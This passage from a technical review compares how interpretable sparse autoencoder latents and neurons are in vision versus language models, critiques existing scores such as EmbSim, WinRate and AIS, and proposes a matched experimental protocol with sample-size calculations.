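An uninformative latent would get an EmbSim of about 0 and a WinRate of about 0.5. The table gives the averages for the SAE and for three sets of neurons. DeCLIP is a version of CLIP that also learns from pairs of images and pairs of texts, and NCL is a further training step that forces CLIP's outputs to be non-negative.

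| Units | EmbSim, images | EmbSim, texts | WinRate, images | WinRate, texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP neurons | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| DeCLIP neurons | 0.06 | −0.07 | 0.61 | 0.46 |
| CLIP with NCL | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| CLIP with SAE | 0.17 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The SAE's coherence score on EmbSim is more than four times as high for texts as for images, but each medium has its own embedding model, and the two models give unrelated items different similarities. Dividing by s⁻, the random level, exaggerates this difference. A similarity 0.05 above the random level gives an EmbSim of 0.17 when s⁻ is 0.29 and 0.74 when s⁻ is 0.068, so the same improvement could produce both of the SAE's scores. The formula is also unstable when s⁻ is close to zero, as it often is for unrelated sentences, and a negative s⁻ reverses the sign.

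Yan and colleagues introduced WinRate to avoid the difference in scale. On this score the SAE's images and texts are practically equal, at 0.60 and 0.61, while the images score higher in the other three rows. Which medium is more coherent therefore depends on the score. The WinRates are also low. If the two sets of similarities are normally distributed with equal spread, a WinRate of 0.60 means the top images are more alike than random ones by only about a third of a standard deviation.

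One reason may be that many latents respond to only one medium. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) reports that when earlier researchers trained SAEs on CLIP's outputs, most latents fired only for images or only for texts. If a latent never fires on images, its "top 20 images" are arbitrary, and averaging over such latents pulls both scores towards chance. *Sparse CLIP* instead builds sparsity into CLIP's training and reports that most of the resulting features respond to both media. Those features would be better suited to this kind of comparison.

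An individual CLIP neuron can be much clearer from its images than from its texts, or the reverse. Yan and colleagues show one whose top texts are about couples cuddling and embracing, but most of its top images share the colour red. Another responds to images with repeated patterns, though only two of its texts mention anything similar. Someone who judged the couples neuron from its images alone would probably name it after the colour.

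These cases may be unusual. Yan and colleagues sorted the units by whether images or texts activated them more strongly. Among the SAE's latents, those that favoured images had an image WinRate only 0.03 higher than those that favoured texts. The researchers note that they ran no human study to check either score.

### Visual and text neurons in one model

*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) applied the explain-and-simulate procedure to neurons, rather than SAE latents, in LLaVA 1.5, which turns an image into visual tokens and processes them along with the text. For each of the model's 352,256 neurons, the researchers found the 50 image-and-text samples, out of 23,000, that activated it most, and counted how often the strong activations fell on visual tokens, text tokens or both. By this measure, 5.4% of neurons were visual, 14.2% were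 text neurons and 5.5% were multimodal, each with a probability above 80%.

They then explained and scored 800 neurons of each type:

1. GPT-4o saw five of the neuron's 20 strongest samples. Text came with an activation for each token, and images came with the inactive parts obscured. It wrote a one-sentence explanation.
2. For text, GPT-4o used the explanation to predict each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. For images, Grounded SAM 2, a system that outlines whatever fits a phrase, marked each visual token as active or inactive.
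3. The score is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true activations on five other samples from the top 20. Multimodal neurons get the average of their image and text correlations.

As a check, the researchers also had GPT-4o write explanations from five samples chosen at random from the whole collection. They repeated everything on a second model, InternVL 2.5.

| Model | Neurons | Explained from top samples | Explained from random samples | Gain |
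|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | Visual | 0.160 | 0.140 | 0.020 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Text | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.091 |
| LLaVA 1.5 | Multimodal | 0.235 | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Visual | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.016 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Text | 0.194 | 0.104 | 0.090 |
| InternVL 2.5 | Multimodal | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.031 |

Text neurons score higher than visual neurons in both models, by 0.080 and 0.046. If the scores within a group have a standard deviation of about 0.2, the standard error of each gap is about 0.01, so the gaps are unlikely to be due to chance.

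The last column may be more informative. Showing GPT-4o the samples that a neuron responds to most, rather than random ones, raised the text score by about 0.09 but the visual score by no more than 0.02. Perhaps the visual explanations were too generic to benefit from better evidence, or perhaps these neurons respond to common things such as people, which also appear in random photographs. In either case, most of the visual score does not depend on identifying what is distinctive about the neuron.

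The gap could also come from the scoring tools. Xu and colleagues tried GPT-4o as the simulator for images, but it could not locate objects precisely enough, so they used Grounded SAM 2 for images and a different simulator for text. Grounded SAM 2 can only mark a token as active or inactive. That limitation alone should lower scores only slightly, since a perfect yes-or-no prediction can still reach a correlation of about 0.85 when activation strengths are evenly spread. Poor outlines are a more likely problem, especially for explanations that do not name an object.

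The neurons also differ. One of the text neurons fires on the first word of each sentence, a rule that is easy to state and predict, and visual neurons have no obvious equivalent. Multimodal neurons would allow a fairer test because the image and text scores would belong to the same neuron, but Xu and colleagues published only the average of the two. If the text score in that average equals the score for text neurons, the image score would be 0.23 in LLaVA and 0.176 in InternVL, well above the scores for visual neurons. That would suggest that visual neurons are harder to explain than multimodal ones, even from images, and that the simulator is not the main problem. Separate image and text scores would show whether this is right.

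### Borrowing names from text

Another approach is to test whether existing labels fit images, instead of naming image latents. Researchers have already labelled the latents of many language-model dictionaries from text, and in a multimodal model the visual tokens pass through the same layers.

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) devised a matching rate to test this in *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*. They connected CLIP to Gemma 2 2B by training a single linear layer while keeping both models fixed, then ran the visual tokens through SAEs that other researchers had trained on Gemma's text activations. They removed latents that fired on more than 5% of images or 0.5% of the original text, because such latents tend to be uninterpretable. For each image, they took the three most active remaining latents and asked GPT-4o whether any of their labels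 strongly matched something in the image.

The baseline replaced each image with a written answer containing the relevant information. Reconstruction error, sparsity and matching rate all converged only around layer 18 of 26. Low matching in earlier layers may only mean that a dictionary trained on text has no latents for the visual information there, so it does not show that this information is hard to judge.

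Kravets and colleagues changed the model so that the labels would fit earlier. Their method, VISTA, trains the linear layer with an extra penalty:

loss = text prediction error + average of ‖SAE(e) − e‖²

Here e is a visual token's activation vector at one of the first five layers, and SAE(e) is its reconstruction by the text SAE. The penalty pushes visual tokens towards vectors that the text dictionary can represent. It tripled the matching rate on average across layers, with DINOv2 as the image encoder and Gemma 2 2B as the language model. The rate was 0.63 on images like those used in training and 0.58 on 500 others, including sketches, clip art and paintings.

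The rate of 0.63 can overstate how often a single label fits, because only one of the three labels has to fit. If the three labels fit independently and equally often, each fits only about 28% of the time. If they tend to fit the same images, each fits more often, up to 63% of the time. Some labels are also broad enough to fit many images, and Kravets and colleagues describe no control that compares the labels with a different image.

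VISTA's improvement does not show that images are easy to judge, because the method makes visual tokens more like text and names them only where the language model already has a suitable latent. Kravets and colleagues acknowledge that rare visual concepts may activate broader, less precise latents. The labels also describe tokens inside the language model, so DINOv2's own latents remain unnamed.

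They found that the image encoder strongly affects whether a judge can trust the position of an activation. For latents whose labels named an object in the picture, they checked whether the most active tile lay inside the box that people had drawn around that object. With Gemma 2 2B, it did 93% of the time for DINOv2 and 70% for I-JEPA, both trained without text, but only 20% for CLIP. A judge shown only the most active tile would therefore usually be looking at the wrong part of a CLIP image. With the larger Gemma 2 9B, CLIP's figure rose to 64%, so the language model matters as well.

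### Comparing the raters

No published study seems to time the same raters on images and on text, or to compare how much raters agree with one another in each medium, though such figures may exist in an appendix somewhere. The closest is *Line of Sight* (Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2025), in which the same people described each unit once from images and once from text.

The dictionaries were ReLU SAEs with an expansion factor of 8 and an average L0 of 5, trained on a mixture of image and text tokens from five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B. Expert raters saw examples from each tenth of a unit's activation range, with images and text shown separately. They wrote a description for each medium or marked the unit as uninterpretable, then said whether the two descriptions matched. This tests whether raters can describe a pattern more than whether they can recognize one, because a rater who sees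 a pattern but cannot describe it has nothing to write.

SAE latents were only slightly more interpretable than neurons, and both were highly interpretable. Matching descriptions became more common in later layers, and neurons were far more likely than latents to be interpretable only from text. Rajaram and colleagues don't give a success rate for each medium or say how they ordered the tasks. A rater who has just named a latent "boots" from its images will find boots in its text more easily, so a fair comparison would give the images and text to different people or randomise their order.

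Comparisons of human and model judges offer indirect evidence. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on training better text SAEs, three annotators predicted activations for 30 latents of Gemma 2 2B. Their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.74. Chiaburu and colleagues also checked their image score against people in a user study, but the two studies used different latents and model judges, so they cannot show whether models are better substitutes for human judges on images or on text.

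Agreement between raters is easy to report. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers independently rated the plausibility of written interpretations for 40 SAE features. They agreed on whether an interpretation passed in 92.5% of cases (Cohen's kappa 0.83). Computing kappa separately for image and text latents would provide the missing comparison, and recording how long each answer took would test the claim about speed.

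Such a study would not have to be large if both tests used the same latents. Rajaram and colleagues sampled 25 latents from each of five layers, or 125 in all. If raters could name 25 of these only from images and 12 only from text, the difference would be about 10 percentage points. The standard test for paired results, which uses only the latents where the two media disagree, gives

z = (25 − 12) / √(25 + 12) ≈ 2.1

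That is just enough to rule out chance at the usual 5% level.

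## Comparing vision and language dictionaries at matched sparsity and width

Most published SAEs handle either images or text, so comparing the two media usually means comparing two dictionaries from two models. A difference in their scores could come from the medium, the models, the design of each SAE or the judge. Matching K and width removes only a small part of this uncertainty. Rajaram and colleagues avoided comparing two dictionaries by having people judge images and text for the same latents.

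### What K counts in each medium

The same K can allow very different numbers of active latents for an image and a text excerpt. Pach and colleagues allowed 20 latents for a whole photograph, while Paulo and Belrose allowed 32 for each text token, so one 32-token excerpt in their intruder test produces 1,024 activations. Patch tokens are more comparable to words than whole images are, but their number depends on how finely the encoder divides the image.

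*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents an open toolkit with more than 80 trained vision SAEs, tries to make sparsity comparable between vision and language SAEs. It cites an L0 of 12 to 74 per token for SAEs on GPT-2 small, and reports more than 500 per patch for its own SAEs on CLIP-B/32, a CLIP encoder with patches 32 pixels wide. One of its explanations for the difference is that this encoder turns an image into only 50 tokens, while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024. Multiplying 500 by 50/1,024 gives about 25, which is within the range cited for GPT-2 small.

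This adjustment treats one picture as equivalent to a 1,024-token document, and the result depends on tile size. For the same picture and the same L0 of 500, a large CLIP encoder with 577 tokens per image would get an adjusted value of about 280.

L0 also varies within a single encoder. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) reports 300 to 700 active latents per patch token, with more at the centre of the image. The CLS token's L0 was low in early layers, similar to a language model's, and much higher from about layer 6 or 7.

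These high values may reflect weak sparsity penalties more than anything about images. For patch tokens in 11 of CLIP's 12 layers, Joseph and colleagues released ReLU SAEs with a penalty weight λ of 0.0000003 or less, an L0 between 758 and 1,008, and an R² of 99%. The SAE for the remaining layer has a λ of 0.0001, an L0 of 89 and an R² of 72%. The number of active latents depends heavily on how much reconstruction error the builders accept. Joseph and colleagues also suggest that images may need a higher K than text, because their SAEs with K = 64 and K = 128 still had polysemantic latents, but they did not measure how polysemanticity changes with K.

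A fair comparison needs a curve of R² against L0 for both vision and language. Lieberum and colleagues provide these curves for language by training SAEs on Gemma 2 at several sparsity levels for each layer and SAE width. They also left out the tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text. Vision researchers would need to take similar care with the few patch tokens that have abnormally large norms, because these can dominate the variance used to compute R².

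R² is a better basis for matching dictionaries than their effect on the model's own task. Replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally makes its predictions worse. Joseph and colleagues found that the same replacement in CLIP sometimes slightly improved image classification, possibly because the SAE removes noise.

### Width, dead latents and training data

Dictionaries of the same width can have different expansion factors. A dictionary of 49,152 latents has an expansion factor of 64 on CLIP-B/32 but about 21 on Gemma 2 2B, whose activation vectors have three times as many dimensions.

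Even a comparison at equal width can mislead if some latents are dead. Joseph and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with K = 64 and 49,152 latents on the CLS tokens of every layer of CLIP-B/32. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the share of live latents they report.

| Layer | R² | Live latents, share | Live latents, number | K divided by live latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 4.9% | 2,400 | 2.7% |
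| 5 | 93% | 21.9% | 10,800 | 0.59% |
| 7 | 90% | 65.8% | 32,400 | 0.20% |
| 9 | 85% | 98.9% | 48,600 | 0.13% |
| 11 | 84% | 98.0% | 48,200 | 0.13% |

These SAEs have the same K, width, model and type of token, yet the average live latent fires 20 times as often in layer 1 as in layer 9. Joseph and colleagues attribute the change in the number of live latents to the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the network. An image encoder and a language model differ in more ways than two layers of the same model do.

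The amount of training data per latent differs even more. An average latent fires on N × L0 / width distinct vectors, where N is the number of distinct training vectors. The vision rows assume that the researchers used all 1.28 million ImageNet training images, and the text rows use an L0 of about 50.

| SAE | Width | Distinct training vectors | Distinct vectors per latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pach and colleagues, expansion factor 4 | 4,096 | 1.28 million | 6,300 |
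| Joseph and colleagues, K = 64 on CLS tokens | 49,152 | 1.28 million | 1,700 |
| Pach and colleagues, expansion factor 64 | 65,536 | 1.28 million | 390 |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 16,384 | 4 billion | 12 million |
| Lieberum and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 524,288 | 8 billion | 760,000 |

Pach and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with 4,096 vectors each, or about 410 million vectors, so they used each image roughly 320 times. The repeats add no new photographs, so a latent that learns from 390 different photographs may still fit accidental features of them. A text latent with 760,000 examples is less likely to do so. SAEs trained on patch tokens have far more data, although neighbouring patches of an image are often nearly the same.

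The vision and language dictionaries must also be scored with the same test. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) uses a multimodal model, MedGemma, to rank five candidate descriptions of a latent's images, so random guessing would give the right description an average rank of 3. The researchers ran this test only on the 100 latents with the highest monosemanticity scores. Their result cannot be compared with a text detection score, which has a chance level of 0.5 and usually covers latents that were not selected for clarity.

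### The 0.35 for vision and the 0.15 for text

Chiaburu and colleagues report a mean autointerpretability score (AIS) of 0.354 for their ReLU SAE on DINOv2 and bird photographs, alongside an approximate text score of 0.15 from *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. They offer the text score as context, but they also write that their SAEs "compare favorably" with those for language models. Both scores come from a mixture of top-activating and random examples, but almost everything else about the two measurements differs.

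| | Vision: 0.35 | Text: 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Model under study | DINOv2, 384 dimensions | Pythia-70M, 512 dimensions |
| Width and expansion factor | 12,288 latents, 32 | 1,024 latents, 2 |
| Active latents per vector | About 6,160 (50%) | At most 1,024 |
| What the judge scores | Captions of image cells, each covering 16 patches | Individual tokens of the original text |
| Judge | Gemma 4, 12 billion parameters | GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 |
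| Latents scored | 100, chosen for high average activation | 150 |
| Material | Photographs of birds | General web text |

The vision SAE activates about six times as many latents for one patch as the text dictionary contains in total. The vision code is barely sparse, even though both are called sparse autoencoders.

The number of latents scored matters little. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.28, the 0.20 gap has a standard error of about 0.04, so the gap is too large to be sampling noise. Chiaburu and colleagues also scored 200 latents of the same SAE and got 0.349, almost the same as for 100. Their preference for latents with high average activation could matter more.

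Several other differences are large enough to account for most of the gap. In Chiaburu and colleagues' own results, the vision score fell to about 0.20 or lower with a smaller Gemma judge, with a different image set, or with a TopK SAE.

The choice of layer also lowers the text score. According to Chiaburu and colleagues, the 0.15 comes from the final layer, where the text study found its SAE latents hardly easier to explain than other directions. The text study suggests that late features may be more complex and easier to explain by their effect on the model's output, which the judge did not see. It also lists the scores of the first five latents in layer 1 (0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19). They average 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.13, which is compatible with the vision score.

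DINOv2's raw neurons score 0.28, and 0.13 of the 0.20 gap existed before SAE training. This is even stronger evidence that we can learn little about dictionaries from the gap. Comparing how much an SAE gains over neurons in each medium would be fairer than comparing the two raw scores, though both media would still need the same judge.

The scores listed by Chiaburu and colleagues are probably specific to the pipelines that produced them, and so not directly comparable. The same list includes scores of about 0.66 and 0.63 for SAEs on protein models, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Taken literally, these would make protein features about four times as interpretable as features of English text. Some of the differences between the vision and language pipelines probably raise the vision score and others, such as the information lost in captions, lower it, so we cannot tell which medium would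 score higher in a matched test.

### The closest existing studies

No study published since mid-2025 appears to have scored image and text SAEs with the same judge at matched sparsity and width, though a few come close in one respect.

*Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026) investigates why multimodal models raise false alarms about construction workers being struck by machinery. The researchers trained TopK SAEs with the same settings (K = 32, expansion factor 4) on one vision layer and three language layers of the same model, and on the projector between the two parts. They then ranked latents by how well each one detects labels such as "worker" or "excavator". This test shows whether a latent is useful for finding excavators, but not whether it also responds to anything the labels do not cover.

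Rajaram and colleagues removed the matching problem by training on 1.5 billion tokens with a balanced mix of images and text, but they did not publish separate success rates for images and text. Olson and colleagues trained SAEs on LLaVA 1.5 and saw latents that responded to the same concept in both media, but they report this only qualitatively. *Sparse CLIP* sorts features by how strongly they respond to images or text, but computes its similarity score on images alone. Yan and colleagues scored one CLIP dictionary on both media, using a different embedding model for each.

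The missing study needs a direct test of interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey that includes multimodal work, stresses that claims about interpretability need different tests and controls from claims about usefulness. Good classifier performance therefore cannot replace a measure of how interpretable the latents are.

### A protocol for a matched comparison

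The following design would separate the effect of the medium from most of the differences above:

1. Choose two models with the same activation dimension. The base-sized DINOv2 and GPT-2 small both have 768 dimensions and 12 layers, so equal width also means equal expansion factor, and the researchers can compare layers at the same depth.
2. Collect equal numbers of patch tokens and text tokens, leaving out text-boundary tokens and abnormally large patches. The ImageNet training images provide about 330 million patch tokens at 256 per image.
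3. Train BatchTopK SAEs in both media with K = 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 and widths of 3,072, 12,288 and 49,152. This makes 15 dictionaries per medium.
4. For each dictionary, record the measured L0, R², the share of dead latents and the density among live latents.
5. Build an untrained control for each dictionary, with random weights and the same K and width.
6. Draw latents at random from those with at least 100 activating examples, and report how many this rule excludes.
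7. Give one multimodal model the same intruder test in both media, with 20 trials per latent, two from each tenth of its activation range.
8. Compare the full distributions of accuracy, not only the means or the best latents.

No control latent corresponds to a particular trained latent, so the subtraction has to use summary figures. For example, researchers can subtract the share of control latents that pass the test from the share of trained latents that do.

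Researchers can compare vision and language dictionaries at equal K, equal R², and equal density among live latents. If vision dictionaries score higher in all three comparisons, sparsity settings are unlikely to explain the difference. If the ranking changes, the answer depends on which comparison the researchers consider fair, and they should report that instead of choosing one.

The choice of encoder could also change the result. Kravets and colleagues counted how many different visual tokens had the strongest activations across a language model's layers. They found an average of about 5 per image with CLIP, 8 with I-JEPA and 9 with DINOv2, so repeating the comparison with CLIP would be a useful check.

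A judge in the intruder test can pick up unintended cues. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports this problem in tests on a model that predicts protein structure. Each trial showed five stretches of protein with some positions marked. The researchers copied the pattern of marks on the intruder from real examples, yet the judge was right 48% of the time when the intruder had an unusual number of marks and 32% otherwise. The latent under test also fired somewhere in the intruder in 329 of 5,640 trials (5.8%), mostly for the latents that fire most often.

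That second fault would lower the denser dictionary's scores in a comparison between images and text. The marks could also give a stronger cue in one medium, because an image latent may cover a large patch of sky while a text latent fires on a single word. Researchers should therefore mark the same number of tokens in all five examples and discard any trial in which the latent fires in the intruder.

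The judge may also be more accurate on text than on images. Researchers could estimate this difference by including sets with known answers, such as four photographs of one kind of animal with a photograph of another, and four passages about one subject with a passage about another. People should also take the test on a subset in both media, because the close agreement that Paulo and Belrose found between people and Claude on text does not show that a model can judge images reliably.

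With 300 latents from each of the 30 trained dictionaries and 30 controls, the design needs 360,000 judge calls. It would need fewer calls if the full sweep used 50 latents per dictionary and only the most important settings used 300.

### How many latents the comparison needs

Suppose a latent passes if the judge finds the intruder in at least 12 of its 20 trials. A judge that guesses would pass about one latent in 10,000. If the judge's true accuracy on a latent is 80%, the latent passes 99% of the time. The pass rate falls to 76% at 65% accuracy and to 25% at 50% accuracy.

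To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two pass rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each side needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

For pass rates of 70% and 80%, this gives 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16) / 0.01 ≈ 290 latents per side.

| Pass rates | Latents needed per side |
|---|---|
| 70% and 75% | 1,250 |
| 70% and 80% | 290 |
| 70% and 85% | 118 |
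| 70% and 90% | 59 |

A study with 56 latents per side, the number that Paulo and Belrose judged, could reliably detect only gaps of about 23 points or more. With 100 latents per side, the gap would have to be at least about 17 points.

Subtracting the control's pass rate increases these sample sizes because that rate is also an estimate. If 30% of untrained latents pass in both media, detecting the same 10-point difference requires about 620 latents from each of the four dictionaries. If only 5% pass, it requires about 365. A small pilot should therefore measure the control's pass rate before the main study.

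Training runs also differ, and testing more latents from one dictionary does not reduce that variation. Suppose pass rates vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one run per medium, this variation alone gives the difference between media a standard error of 4.2 points, which is too large for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point gap. With three runs per medium, about 550 latents per medium (roughly 180 per run) would be enough without the control subtraction.
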